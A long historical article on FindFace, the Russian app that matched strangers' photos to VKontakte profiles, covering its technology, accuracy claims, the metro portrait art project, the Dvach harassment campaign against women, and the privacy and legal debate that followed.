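# FindFace: the Russian app that matched strangers' photos to VKontakte profiles, 2016 to 2018

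## How FindFace was built and how it found a profile, 2015 to February 2016

FindFace was a Russian website and phone app that took a photo of a stranger and returned social media profiles of people with similar faces. It launched on 18 February 2016, and its makers presented it as a dating service. Within two months, an artist had used it to identify passengers on the St. Petersburg metro, and users of an anonymous forum had used it to expose and harass women. Those episodes made it famous and showed that a phone picture and a social network full of public portraits could be enough to identify a stranger.

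The network was VKontakte (VK), Russia's counterpart to Facebook. It had some 200 million accounts according to the South China Morning Post's *The end of anonymity*, a Washington Post story from May 2016, though Worldcrunch put the number at 350 million. VK suited a face search unusually well because its profile pictures were all public (Frankle, 2016, *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity*). A user who wanted to stay out of the search had to delete the profile. The security company Kaspersky noted that past profile photos were also public, since VK kept them in an album that the owner could empty but not hide.

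### Two teams and a license

FindFace's face recognition came from NtechLab, a Moscow start-up originally spelled N-Tech.Lab. Its founder, Artem Kukharenko, had studied face recognition at Moscow State University and then worked at Samsung on neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. In *The end of privacy*, a July 2016 report for the news site Meduza, the journalist Turovsky traced the company to a hobby project. Over the New Year holidays of 2015, Kukharenko trained a network on 150 photos of dogs and turned it into Magic Dog, an app that guessed a dog's breed. The app drew about 10,000 downloads and poor reviews, and one reviewer suggested extending it to people.

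Kukharenko took the app to a Russian venture fund, Typhon Digital Development, and the talks led to a company in which he held a quarter of the shares. In May 2015 he and two other programmers moved into an office and spent their first money on four servers. The other founder was Alexander Kabakov. Splinter's *This face recognition company is causing havoc in Russia* (late April 2016) describes him as a digital communications consultant, while Turovsky calls him the company's investor.

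In January 2016, after NtechLab had done well in an international contest, Maxim Perlin of the advertising agency Blacklight asked Kukharenko why the company was not selling to the public. Perlin proposed searching VK because the network let outside developers extract users' photos. Kukharenko was not very interested, Turovsky writes, but he agreed to supply the algorithm for what Perlin described as "annual payments of moderate size." Perlin then hired two developers and a manager, who built the app and the website around NtechLab's search engine.

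Before the launch, Perlin's team tested the search on extras in the film *The Barber of Siberia* and found the VK account of a man in a white wig from a crowd scene. They also tested it on stills from Russian pornographic films and photos from prostitution websites, so they knew the app could identify women from such pictures. On launch day, Perlin wrote on Facebook that the service "brings anonymity to an end," and gave the example of photographing a pretty girl in a club and then messaging her.

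Press accounts disagree about who created or owned FindFace. The South China Morning Post named Kabakov and Kukharenko as its creators, The Washington Times (2016) credited NtechLab, and Worldcrunch called NtechLab the owner. VentureBeat named a developer, Trinity Digital, that Turovsky's account does not mention. East-West Digital News' *Award-winning Russian face recognition technology used to harass young women* has almost the same wording as VentureBeat's account but names NtechLab instead of Trinity Digital.

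Turovsky's version deserves the most weight, because he interviewed both Perlin and Kukharenko and because an NtechLab spokesperson told Splinter that FindFace "was made by our friends." In his version, Perlin's team ran the app and NtechLab owned the algorithm. The two were not fully separate, though. NtechLab helped with the launch, and Kukharenko presented FindFace in company slides as NtechLab's large-scale search engine, including details of the load on the servers.

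### From a photo to a list of profiles

Those slides contain the most detailed technical description of the service. In *Real time planetary scale face recognition system*, Kukharenko described the whole process to biometrics specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *IBPC 2016 Presentations* (2016) lists the talk under 5 May 2016, eleven weeks after the launch.

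The software first looked for a face in the uploaded photo, which took about 150 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It then aligned the face to a standard position and evened out the brightness, to reduce the effect of a tilted head or a dark room. FaceN, NtechLab's neural network, turned the aligned face into a feature vector, a short list of numbers that represents the face. This took 143 milliseconds on a processor, or 9 on a graphics card. The search engine then compared the new vector with the stored vectors of VK profile photos and ranked the photos by how close their vectors were to it, which took another 130 milliseconds. With FaceN running on a processor, these times add up to a little over 0.4 seconds, which fits the half second that Kukharenko gave for a search. The user saw the profile photos of the most likely matches and could click through to the public pictures on each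 account.

Nobody at NtechLab chose what the numbers in a vector should measure, and Turovsky reports that the staff did not know what many of them meant. The vectors are useful because of how the network learns. NtechLab kept its design secret, but Google had published a comparable system a year earlier. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained their network on triplets of photos: an anchor photo *a*, a second photo *p* of the same person, and a photo *n* of somebody else. They wanted every triplet to satisfy

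‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f(a) is the vector for photo *a*, the double bars measure the distance between two vectors, and α is a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, two photos of one person must lie closer together than photos of two different people, with some room to spare. Whenever a triplet breaks the rule, training adjusts the network a little. After millions of photos the network places new faces sensibly too, including faces that it never met in training. Kukharenko listed this rule, the triplet loss, alongside two other common ones without indicating which of them FaceN used.

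NtechLab trained FaceN on 20 million face photos, which took three weeks on three graphics cards. The index held 250 million photos of 90 million people, and five rented Amazon servers could handle 50 requests a second. Frankle thought the makers had most likely downloaded the pictures one by one, either through VK's developer interface or with a program that visited every profile.

Turovsky's report gives a much smaller index, of "3 million photos," which cannot be right if the slides are roughly accurate. Kukharenko also mentions more than 300 million photos in the slides, so the English version of the Meduza article may be missing two zeros.

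Searching a quarter of a billion photos in half a second sounds expensive, and it would be if the computer had to look at the photos. It looks only at the vectors, which it computed in advance. In Digital Trends' *This scrappy Russian startup is beating Google and Facebook at facial recognition*, Kukharenko put the length of a vector at 80 numbers. At four bytes per number, that makes 320 bytes per face and 80 gigabytes for the whole index, which a handful of servers can hold in working memory. Comparing two such vectors takes about 240 additions, subtractions and multiplications. (The slides have an even shorter vector, of "up to 16 floats," which would shrink the index to 16 gigabytes. The trade article *On the Russian face recognition algorithm that beat Google* gives 160 numbers for a later version.)

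Even so, 240 operations on each of 250 million photos makes 60 billion operations per search, or 3 trillion a second at 50 searches a second. Engineers reduce this work by comparing only some of the photos in full. *Face Search at Scale* (Wang, Otto and Jain, 2015) describes one method. The system cut each vector into pieces and replaced each piece with the number of the nearest entry in a small codebook, so that estimating a distance took only a few table lookups and additions. It used these estimates to make a shortlist, which a slower, more accurate program then ranked. In a gallery of 80 million faces, the system took seven seconds to find a photo of the younger Boston Marathon bomber, which it ranked eighth.

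NtechLab did something similar. Mikhail Ivanov, its later chief executive, told the trade site asmag.com that the search had two phases, the first very fast and the second more accurate. According to Digital Trends' *Russian startup plans commercial launch of scarily accurate facial recognition tech*, searching a database ten times as large took only 1.5 times as long, whereas comparing a face with every photo would take ten times as long. These figures are NtechLab's own. Tarantool's *Recognizing objects using a billion-image database*, a later page by a vendor whose database NtechLab went on to use, describes the FindFace of 2016 as a prototype with corrupted databases and comparisons that took more than ten seconds. The page may refer to NtechLab's system for security cameras rather than to Perlin's app.

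### The MegaFace contest

NtechLab's reputation and much of the press coverage of FindFace rested on a contest that the University of Washington opened on 30 September 2015. The best algorithms already scored above 99 percent on the usual face recognition test, so Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) designed a harder one, described in *The MegaFace Benchmark*. They collected about a million photos of more than 690,000 people from the photo site Flickr to serve as distractors, which are strangers' faces among which an algorithm had to find the right one.

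The procedure resembles a FindFace search. The organizers hid one photo of a known person among the million distractors, searched with another photo of the same person, and checked whether the hidden photo came out first. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which it did. They ran the test with two sets of people. FaceScrub supplied 50 photos each of 80 celebrities. FG-NET supplied 975 photos of 82 people at different ages, in some cases more than 40 years apart.

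| Algorithm | Training photos | Rank-1, celebrities (FaceScrub) | Rank-1, across ages (FG-NET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab FaceN, large model | 18.4 million | 73.30% | 52.71% |
| Google FaceNet | over 500 million | 70.49% | 74.59% |
| FaceAll (Beijing), better celebrity result | 839,000 | 64.80% | 25.02% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.36% | 12.31% |
| NtechLab FaceN, small model | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.16% |
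| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.70% | 15.77% |

NtechLab beat Google by less than three points on the celebrity test, a remarkable result because Google had trained on more than 25 times as many photos. It lost by almost 22 points on FG-NET, which tests recognition across ages. That loss matters for an app that compared new snapshots with profile pictures that could be years old, although FG-NET includes childhood photos and is a harder test than most VK albums would be.

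More than 100 groups registered for the contest, but only five delivered results by the deadline, three weeks after the start. East-West Digital News nevertheless wrote that NtechLab had beaten more than 100 competitors. Turovsky gives the right scores but confuses the tests, attributing the 73.3 percent to people "from the same age group" and the 52 percent to a "database experiment." The organizers could not explain NtechLab's success. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman told Splinter that they had received only the vectors and had no access to the algorithm.

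### What "70 percent" meant

Most articles about FindFace gave its accuracy as about 70 percent. The South China Morning Post said this applied if the user had a photo of the person and the person had a profile. Perlin told Turovsky that the technology identified about 70 percent of the people who used VK. Worldcrunch reported that the makers claimed 73 percent, close to the rate that the artist Egor Tsvetkov gave for the young people he photographed. But 73 percent is the MegaFace score for celebrities, in a gallery 250 times smaller than the FindFace index.

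Kukharenko gave the specialists at NIST more exact figures. In searches of 250 million photos, he said, the right person came first 60 percent of the time (rank-1 accuracy). In searches of more than 300 million VK photos, the right person was among the first ten results just over 70 percent of the time (rank-10 accuracy), and the user still had to pick from those ten. He did not explain which photos he had searched with, so an outsider cannot check either number. Both are consistent with accuracy falling as the gallery grows. NtechLab's score fell from 95 percent with 10,000 photos to 73 percent with a million, and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues expected rates to keep falling in larger galleries.

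If someone searches for 100 strangers, and we assume that 20 of them have no VK profile, the app can find at most 80. It ranks the right profile first for 60 percent of those 80, or 48 people, and in the top ten for 70 percent, or 56 people. The other 44 searches return only other people's profiles, 24 because the app missed a profile that existed and 20 because there was none to find. A user who always trusts the first result will be wrong in 52 of the 100 searches.

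FindFace could in principle have shown only faces above some level of similarity and returned nothing when it had no good match, but a strict threshold can miss many people who are in the gallery being searched. On a benchmark of difficult photos, the system that Wang and colleagues built ranked the right person first in 82 percent of searches when that person was certain to be in the gallery. When they set the threshold so that only 1 percent of searches for absent people produced a false match, the system missed 61.7 percent of the people who were present. FindFace was a dating app, so its developers had little reason to be strict. Kabakov even recommended it for finding people who looked like a celebrity or a former partner.

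Photo quality also affected the results. When Kaspersky's editors tried the service in April 2016, it found nine out of ten colleagues who posed for the camera. With photos taken secretly on the street or in the subway, accuracy fell to a half or even a third of that. The service often failed to detect a face in pictures taken from a long distance until the editors zoomed in or cropped. Hoods, averted heads and thick-framed glasses also caused problems. Ten colleagues are a very small sample, and nine hits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100. The drop is still plausible. Anton Konushin, who had taught Kukharenko at Moscow State University, told Turovsky that a network does worse the less a picture resembles its training photos. If secret photos cut the rate in the example above by the same factor, the number of people found in the top ten would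 fall from 56 to between 19 and 28.

Kaspersky's editors also found another kind of error, in which FindFace matched the face correctly but gave the wrong name. One of their colleagues never posted photos of himself on social networks, yet FindFace found his face on the profile of someone who had copied his picture from another site and used it under a false name.

### Users and prices

NtechLab's spokesperson told Splinter in late April 2016 that people had downloaded the app more than 400,000 times. The Washington Times reported 600,000 downloads on 22 June. Perlin told Turovsky that the app had passed 1.3 million downloads by the end of June and that people had run about 300,000 searches on the website. Downloads are very unlikely to have doubled in a week, so either the newspaper's figure was already old or the two figures were counted differently.

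Kukharenko also told Digital Trends that FindFace had made about one quadrillion photo comparisons. If he counted each search as a comparison with all 250 million photos, that is roughly four million searches, most of which would have to have come from phones.

The first 30 searches were free. According to Turovsky, in mid-2016 a subscription for 149 rubles a month (about $2.50) allowed up to 75 searches, and one for 459 rubles (about $7) also hid the subscriber's own profile from the results. Perlin said he was selling about 100 premium subscriptions a day, which at those prices comes to between $250 and $700 a day. He said these sales were enough, with a staff of three, to recover the initial investment and turn a profit.

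## The metro portraits and the harassment of women, March and April 2016

FindFace drew little attention in its first month, until Andrei Mima, a software developer from St. Petersburg, wrote a VK post on 24 March 2016 about two women he had met on Nevsky Prospect, the city's main street, in the summer of 2010. According to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses*, the women had asked him to take a picture of them, but he never got their contact details. Six years later he uploaded the picture to FindFace, found both women and sent them the photo. He called the service "Shazam for people," after the app that recognizes songs.

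IBTimes UK reports that the search took a second and that the post quickly went viral. The search may have been easier than it sounds, because old VK profile pictures stayed public and FindFace could have compared the 2010 photo with portraits from about the same time. Mima was recommending the app, but he noted briefly at the end that the implications for privacy were a little alarming. Neither Global Voices nor Splinter reports what the two women thought about being found.

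Turovsky dates the surge of interest in FindFace to this post, which he says looks suspiciously like a paid advertisement. He gives no evidence of payment, but he describes Perlin, whose team ran the app, as an expert in viral campaigns. In 2010 Perlin helped produce an erotic calendar of female students for Vladimir Putin's birthday. By Perlin's account, it sold about 80,000 copies. So the suspicion is reasonable, though a satisfied user could have written the same post.

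### "Your Face Is Big Data"

Less than two weeks after Mima's post, the press began to report on a different use of the app. Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old student at the Rodchenko Art School in Moscow, had photographed about 100 people who sat across from him on the metro, according to Computerworld's *Your face is big data* (2016). He did not ask their permission. He ran the portraits through FindFace and published the results online as "Your Face Is Big Data," with each metro portrait on the left and photos from the person's VK profile on the right. The passengers look tired and bundled up on the metro and often pose or smile in their VK photos. Tsvetkov told Turovsky that people seemed more alive to him on social networks than in real life.

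IBTimes UK writes that Tsvetkov started the experiment after reading Mima's post, but this is hard to fit with the dates. Krishna and Stepanov report in *This Photographer Used An App To Find The Profile Pictures Of People* that he took photographs for two months, and the first press reports appeared on 6 April, only 13 days after Mima's post. They also write that FindFace gave him the idea, but two months is a little too long for that too, since the app had been out for less than seven weeks by then.

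Tsvetkov told Computerworld that he easily found 60 to 70 percent of the passengers aged about 18 to 35. The app worked only half as often for older people, according to Global Voices' *The Russian Art of Meta-Stalking*, which would put their rate at 30 to 35 percent. Worldcrunch attributes the gap to fewer older people using social networks. Splinter left out the age limit and reported that Tsvetkov had identified 70 percent of all the strangers. The overall rate must have been lower than that, but calculating it requires knowing how many of the hundred were young.

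Even the lower figure for young passengers is higher than what Kaspersky's editors got from photos they took secretly. Tsvetkov had an advantage because he was a trained photographer and his subjects sat still a short distance away. Kaspersky thought a usable picture in the subway required a tripod or a good camera. Tsvetkov decided for himself which matches were right and never spoke to the passengers, so some of his pairs may show two different people.

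He wanted to warn people. In a statement to the photography magazine *Bird In Flight*, which AdLand's *End of anonymity* paraphrases in English, he argued that people keep to themselves in public but open up their lives online, unaware that a photograph now connects the two. He called this "digital narcissism" and thought it often provokes stalking. It also interested him that the state had lost its monopoly on identifying people from photos and video. He told Krishna and Stepanov that he had written no code and bought no expensive program, and that "anyone can do the same thing as I did." He told Computerworld that acting like a stalker made him uncomfortable.

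In Deutsche Welle's *When citizens spy*, Tsvetkov said his project illustrated the future that awaits us if we keep disclosing as much as we do now. This warning put much of the responsibility on the people who post pictures, but VK users had less choice than it suggested because they could not hide their profile pictures.

Tomchak said in *Your face is big data*, a short film for the BBC, that the project had more than 70,000 views. Krishna and Stepanov described Russian reactions to the use of the app as generally positive, and many people remarked that it was already easy to find someone's profile. They had asked BuzzFeed Russia's followers on VK, who are not a representative sample of the public.

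### The objections to the project

Ellery Roberts Biddle, the advocacy director of Global Voices, thought the project did some of the harm it warned about. Tsvetkov had no permission to take or publish the photos, she wrote, and he made no effort to hide the passengers' identities. She expected him to reply that the portraits revealed no more than the pictures people had posted on VK themselves. She argued that context matters, because a photo of a woman in a pretty dress may look innocent on her own profile and mean something else in a series that presents her as a stalker would see her.

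Biddle also objected that Tsvetkov had made the images more prominent and easier to find. She noted that courts have taken this "discoverability" into account, reasoning that the effect of online content depends partly on how easily people can find it. A profile picture that a few dozen friends look at is already public, but it is far more likely to reach an employer or a former partner once it appears in a project with 70,000 views.

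When Global Voices asked Tsvetkov whether his project endangered the people in it, he said that it was too early to tell and that "we should wait and see how it develops." He added that a serial killer or a debt collector could in theory use FindFace. His reply was about the app, but Biddle had objected to what Tsvetkov did with it. FindFace had led Tsvetkov to the passengers' profiles, so he could have written to them and published only the portraits of those who agreed. That weakens the strongest defense he could have offered, that viewers had to see the faces to judge how well the matching worked. Global Voices obscured every face when it reprinted his pictures, and Sophos declined to link to the project in *Facial recognition used to strip sex workers of anonymity*.

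Global Voices also tried the method on Tsvetkov. Its reporters used the portrait from his magazine interview to find his VK account, which had about a dozen selfies and very little personal information.

### The Dvach campaign

On 9 April, three days after the first press reports about Tsvetkov, users of Dvach (2ch), a Russian imageboard where people post pictures and text without accounts, began a campaign to identify women who had appeared in pornography. They also tried to identify women with listings on Intimcity, a website that advertises prostitution. They used FindFace to match pictures of the women with VK profiles, which often gave them a real name and a list of friends.

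Exposure could do a great deal of damage because many of these women kept their work separate from the rest of their lives. Kaspersky's *How trolls use Findface against porn actresses* (2016) explains that Russian performers, unlike American ones, did not advertise their careers on social networks, and that many of their acquaintances may not have known what they did for a living. Dvach users set out to expose them by sending messages to the women and to their families and friends, in some cases with the explicit photos. According to Turovsky, the users encouraged one another to write to husbands. They also posted ordinary pictures of the women on the forum, showing them with their children, with their parents or at university.

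Some of the people who got these messages rebuffed the senders. Turovsky quotes an exchange in which a Dvach user asked a woman's acquaintance whether it was okay to do pornography for a living. The acquaintance answered that it was nobody else's business and asked who the user was.

The participants claimed to be acting out of moral outrage and called women in the sex industry "corrupt and deceptive." They also complained in their posts, Global Voices noted, that such women usually ignored men like them. That complaint fits their conduct better than moral outrage does. They had collected the pornography themselves, they sent it to people who had not asked for it, and they targeted only the women, not the studios or the customers. Worldcrunch nonetheless takes their claim of moral outrage at face value and describes them as "anti-pornography advocates."

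Kaspersky reported on 22 April that several women had deleted their VK pages and Instagram accounts. Deleting a page protected against new searches, since Kaspersky's editors removed their own photos from VK and found that FindFace could no longer find them. But the Dvach users had already saved copies of the women's profiles and shared them so that the material would survive if a woman closed her account or changed her settings.

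Kaspersky also saw screenshots in which women denied any connection to pornography and friends angrily defended them. The harassers chose and published those screenshots, which makes them weak evidence of how most of the women or their families reacted. Global Voices, Kaspersky and Turovsky did not interview any of the women targeted in this campaign, and what happened to their jobs and relationships is unknown.

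The number of women targeted is also unknown. Worldcrunch writes that the campaign revealed the identities of "hundreds of young Russian women," but gives no source for the number. The amount of press coverage doesn't help in estimating it, because Cuthbertson's Newsweek article, Sophos and IBTimes UK all relied on Global Voices and the Russian news site TJournal for their accounts of the campaign.

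### How a wrong match could expose someone else

When a performer had no VK profile, or FindFace missed it, the first result was the VK user who looked most like her. A Dvach user eager for a match could then send explicit pictures to that woman's parents and say they showed their daughter. Kaspersky warned that the campaign could easily harm a woman who had never taken part in any erotic project.

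A woman whom the app had misidentified would have had trouble clearing her name. Many of the women it had identified correctly would also have denied being in the pictures, so the harassers had no reason to believe her denial. Her relatives might have doubted her too, because the face in the pictures resembled hers.

A correct match could also lead to the wrong person, because someone who advertises on a prostitution website can use a copied photo. FindFace would then identify the owner of the face, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Kaspersky's editors had already found a stranger's profile that used a copied photo of their colleague. Kaspersky describes the danger of mistaken identity but reports no case of it, so it is unknown whether the campaign targeted anyone by mistake in this way. It seems likely, since users ran many searches and checked the matches only by eye.

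### What VKontakte and Perlin did

The Dvach users had also set up a group on VK, where participants were supposed to post links to the copied profiles. An anti-sexist community on the network complained, and VK quickly banned the group. In a notice on the page, VK said it had blocked the group for organizing an attack on VK pages or communities.

The ban closed only one of the campaign's meeting places. When Kaspersky wrote about the campaign almost two weeks after it began, a thread with the matched photos was still online outside VK. Kaspersky advised VK users to hide their list of friends and limit who could message them, because harassers first go after the people closest to their target. Sophos cited the campaign as a reason to set photos to private, but on VK this would not have covered the profile pictures that FindFace searched.

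Perlin told TJournal that several victims had complained to FindFace, Cuthbertson reports. He said he could not prevent people from using the service this way, but was ready to provide any information needed to find those responsible. He also pointed out that illegally distributing pornography is a felony in Russia. That law might have covered the explicit pictures the harassers sent to families, but it would not obviously have covered naming a woman, copying her public profile or telling her mother what she did for a living. Splinter described Russia's laws on online abuse as sparse.

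Perlin was partly right that he could not prevent such use. The software could not distinguish a face in a film still from any other face, and it could not detect what a user meant to do with a name. But he could have protected people from being found. FindFace's more expensive subscription shows that the developers could remove a profile from the search, and they could have done this for free for the women who complained. Global Voices and Cuthbertson do not mention any such offer.

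In an email to Worldcrunch, Kukharenko expressed regret about certain uses of the app and offered to help the police prevent illegal ones. It is not known whether the police asked him or Perlin for information. Global Voices, Kaspersky and Turovsky report no arrest or prosecution of anyone who took part in the campaign.

### Whether the art project caused the campaign

Global Voices wrote that Tsvetkov "seems to have inspired" the harassment, and Gizmodo's *Creeps Are Using a Neural Network to Dox Porn Actresses* presented it as his warning coming true. The campaign came three days after the press reports, which suggests a connection. Turovsky offers more specific evidence, writing that someone posted a link to the project on Dvach and that users there created the thread in which they coordinated the harassment. If he is right, at least some of them came to FindFace through Tsvetkov's portraits.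 They would not have been the only ones, since Worldcrunch reports that downloads rose sharply after the project appeared and quickly passed 450,000.

The women might have been harassed even without him. Mima's post had already made the app popular, and Perlin was promoting it as a way to find any attractive stranger. Dvach users later did much the same thing with less prompting. According to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*, they began searching for women from pornographic videos and escort sites in February 2019, when internet users discovered a similar service called FindClone. AlgorithmWatch mentions no art project behind those searches. In 2020 Dvach users exposed the Russian actresses in a pornographic horror film by the singer Till Lindemann, apparently without any face recognition.

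The comparison with 2019 is imperfect, because by then the forum had done it once and its users knew how such a service could be used. The 2020 case shows that they could find some targets without a face search, but an unknown woman in an old video would have been much harder to trace that way. Tsvetkov's project probably determined when the campaign started, but the hostility toward these women did not come from him. With a cheap and popular app available, someone on the forum would very likely have had the same idea soon.

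### Whether the developers could have foreseen it

Before the launch, Perlin's team had already thought of using the app to identify women who appeared in pornographic films or on prostitution websites. It tested the app on pictures from both kinds of source, the same two that Dvach users turned to in April. Turovsky describes a successful match only for the film extra in the white wig, so it is unclear how many women the team found. The number matters little to whether the team foresaw this use, because it could not have run the test without thinking of it.

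Perlin may not have imagined an organized campaign of messages to families, but he did expect some kind of trouble. After the harassment, he told Tsargrad, a Russian Orthodox internet channel, "We realized there might be violations of the law." He had also advertised the app as a way to contact strangers who had not given out their names, so it was a short step from identifying someone to messaging them. His later comments do not suggest that the campaign changed his mind about the test. Turovsky quotes him as saying that "identifying porn actresses is fun and kind of cool."

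Entry 315 of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI systems, is titled *Facial Recognition Service Abused to Target Russian Porn Actresses*. It dates the incident to 9 April 2016 and names NtechLab as the alleged developer and deployer of the system, but Perlin's team ran the app. The entry relies on a single report, by Global Voices, which calls Perlin the founder of FindFace and does not mention NtechLab. An automatic classifier filed the case under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation," although the harassers were not trying to deceive or cheat anyone. Perlin's team also carried out the tests, and Turovsky does not report whether Kukharenko knew about them.

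## Press coverage and the argument over privacy, from late April 2016

Global Voices wrote about Tsvetkov's portraits in English on 7 April. Two weeks later it reported on the Dvach campaign, and larger outlets took up that story. On 29 April Cuthbertson covered it for Newsweek and Ethan Chiel for Splinter, then called Fusion. Chiel also sent questions to NtechLab, whose spokesperson answered some of them. Perlin's team did not reply to him.

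The Guardian followed on 17 May with an interview of Kabakov by Shaun Walker. The Washington Post retold that interview a day later, and Fortune and The Atlantic published opinion pieces within a week. Turovsky's investigation for Meduza, the longest account, came out in July and added information about the tests before the launch, the terms of the license and a case involving hidden cameras in toilets.

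### What reporters checked and what they repeated

Most of the articles gave the 70 percent figure without saying what it measured. Walker wrote of "70% reliability" in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Russia Provides Glimpse Of A Future* (2016), and Privacy International's *Facial recognition app may end public anonymity in Russia* repeated the phrase. The South China Morning Post stated the number as fact in its headline but called it a claim in its photo caption. In Kukharenko's slides, the figure meant that the right person was among the first ten results. Techdirt thought even 70 percent was not that good, but worried about what better hardware or a government's photo database might make possible.

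Few journalists tried the app themselves. The Post relied on Kaspersky's test. The fuller version of its story, which ran in Jewish World Review, reports only that the app identified nine out of ten colleagues who had posed. It leaves out the much poorer results with photos taken secretly, although the article is about identifying "random passersby." It also cites Fusion in blaming the harassment on users of 4chan, an American forum, but Chiel's Fusion article had referred to Dvach, which it called the Russian variation of 4chan.

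The reported size of the database also grew. According to Techdirt's summary of the Guardian story, four ordinary servers searched around a billion photos. Kukharenko's slides, twelve days older, listed 250 million in the index. Kabakov told the Guardian that the algorithm could search a billion photos in less than a second, so the larger number may be the software's capacity rather than the size of FindFace's database. The Guardian's figure of three million searches is more plausible, because it is close to the four million implied by Kukharenko's figure of a quadrillion comparisons.

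### Whether it could happen outside Russia

In *Our Facial Recognition Nightmare Is Upon Us*, published in Fortune, Roberts (2016) imagined someone standing outside a gay bar, a mosque or an AIDS clinic and identifying everyone who went in. He wanted Congress to restrict the use of biometrics. The Department of Commerce had tried to create rules for face recognition, but the effort had collapsed the year before, when privacy advocates walked out over the industry's refusal to compromise. That left a few lawsuits against companies such as Facebook and Google under an Illinois law. Roberts also asked what would happen if someone copied Facebook's photos the way a programmer had copied VK's.

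Jonathan Frankle, a technologist at Georgetown Law, thought this unlikely. He explained in his Atlantic essay, *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity*, that Facebook cuts off visitors who load too many pages too quickly. Perlin gave a similar reason for covering only VK, telling Turovsky that Facebook and Instagram did not let outside developers extract images.

Frankle considered the database more dangerous than the algorithm. Facebook compared the faces in an uploaded photo only with those of the user's friends, whereas FindFace compared them with every profile picture on VK. He expected the same method to spread to smaller collections, such as campus directories and staff lists, which a program can copy without being noticed. In 2011, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University had already downloaded the profile pictures of everyone in the university's Facebook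 network, compared them with webcam photos of volunteers, and identified almost a third of the volunteers.

Frankle suggested that Facebook let people show strangers a different picture, or a blurred one. VK could have done the same, which would have protected users from FindFace without making them leave the network.

### The makers' defenses

Kabakov told Tech Insider, in an interview that The Washington Times summarized, that "FindFace is an instrument," so people with bad intentions could of course use it. NtechLab's spokesperson told Splinter that all such technologies have good and bad effects "depending on who uses it." The software gave harassers no special advantage, but its makers had chosen and advertised a purpose for it. Kabakov's example in the Guardian was to photograph someone you like, find out who they are and send them a friend request.

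The spokesperson also promised that NtechLab would monitor customers of its planned business service and ban those who used it inappropriately. She did not say what would count as inappropriate, and the algorithms for detecting it were still in development. If a supplier can ban abusive customers, it has some responsibility for what they do, though calling the product an instrument tends to obscure this. By the time of a later Splinter interview, *The Russian face recognition company that could end public anonymity*, the company had a policy limiting American customers to "lawful purposes." That would do little to restrain a repressive government, because such a government writes its own laws. Asked about such governments, Kabakov replied that they could intrude on private life without face recognition. This is true, but it would take them more effort for each person.

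Kukharenko compared FindFace to Google because both searched information that was already public. Krishna and Stepanov found that many of the Russians who answered BuzzFeed's question about Tsvetkov's project were untroubled for much the same reason. But someone who types a name into Google already knows the name, while a FindFace user had only a face. Frankle notes that Google's image search could find copies of a picture but did not use face recognition to find other pictures of the same person. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, called face recognition the only technology that Google had built and then decided to stop.

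Schmidt's remark also counts against Kabakov's argument that the technology was coming anyway. Google had the technology and chose not to offer a public face search, so technical progress alone does not explain why the public got one. Kabakov told the Guardian, "You just have to live with that," and he and Kukharenko told Tech Insider that governments and security firms already had similar tools. Roberts thought Kabakov was probably right that nobody could reverse the progress.

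Kabakov also presented the app as a public service. "It is a warning of some kind," he told Bloomberg, advising people to be more careful about what they put online. VK did not let users hide their profile pictures, so they could act on this advice only by deleting them. The advice did little for people whose pictures others had posted, like the Kaspersky employee whose photo turned up on a stranger's profile. NtechLab was also an odd source for it, since a search engine for faces is worth less when people post fewer photos of themselves.

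Finally, the makers argued that safety matters more than privacy. Kukharenko told Turovsky that this was his view "as a common man." Perlin called privacy overrated and said he would happily let the security services read about his sex life, because he was sure nobody was interested. The Dvach campaign had already shown that strangers can take a strong interest in someone's private life, and losing their privacy made the women it targeted less safe. Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer with the internet freedom group RosKomSvoboda, told Worldcrunch that face recognition also made it easy to keep records of who attends protests, which he considered a particular threat in a country that restricts its citizens' rights.

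### Paying to stay out of the results

When Perlin appeared on Tsargrad after the harassment, the host asked what people could do if they did not want to be in a global database. Perlin said they should ask themselves why they didn't want to be there. When pressed, he said, "You can pay for a premium account." Hiding a profile from FindFace cost 459 rubles a month, or roughly $84 a year.

The obvious objection is that Perlin's team had put these people, who had never joined FindFace, into a search that exposed them and then charged them to leave it. Someone with nothing shameful to hide could still want to leave. The host had just described how a robber could photograph a man coming out of an expensive boutique, trace him and ambush him.

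Perlin's sales figures suggest very few people bought this protection. At 100 premium subscriptions a day, he would have sold about 13,000 between the launch and the end of June, when the index covered some 90 million people. Many of those subscribers probably wanted more searches rather than protection. Turovsky also uses the term "premium account" for a subscription that allowed up to 300 searches a month. If this was the same product, the people who used the app most could also hide from other users' searches.

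### The legal position in 2016

The main legal analysis in the press came from Damir Gainutdinov of Agora, a Russian human rights group. In Meduza's *FindFace, Lose Hope* (28 April 2016), he said everything FindFace did counted as processing personal data under Russian law. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for media and communications, treated any information about a person as personal data. It had taken Lurkmore, a satirical online encyclopedia, to court on this basis for using a photo of the musician Valery Syutkin in a meme.

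Companies that process Russians' personal data have to notify Roskomnadzor. Gainutdinov looked for N-Tech.Lab on the regulator's website and did not find it, which he said could be grounds for a fine. He thought the company was foreign, and Meduza's editors corrected him. Perlin's team ran the app, but he searched only for N-Tech.Lab, so his search does not show whether the team had notified the regulator.

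Gainutdinov nevertheless gave users little hope. He said they had consented to the processing of their data and public images by registering with VK, and that paragraph 5.8 of the user agreement allowed VK to pass such information to outside developers. He concluded that FindFace did not differ fundamentally from Google's image search. But allowing VK to share a photo with a developer does not obviously allow the developer to build a face search with it. The agreement also could not establish consent for people without VK accounts, whose faces FindFace processed whenever a user uploaded their picture.

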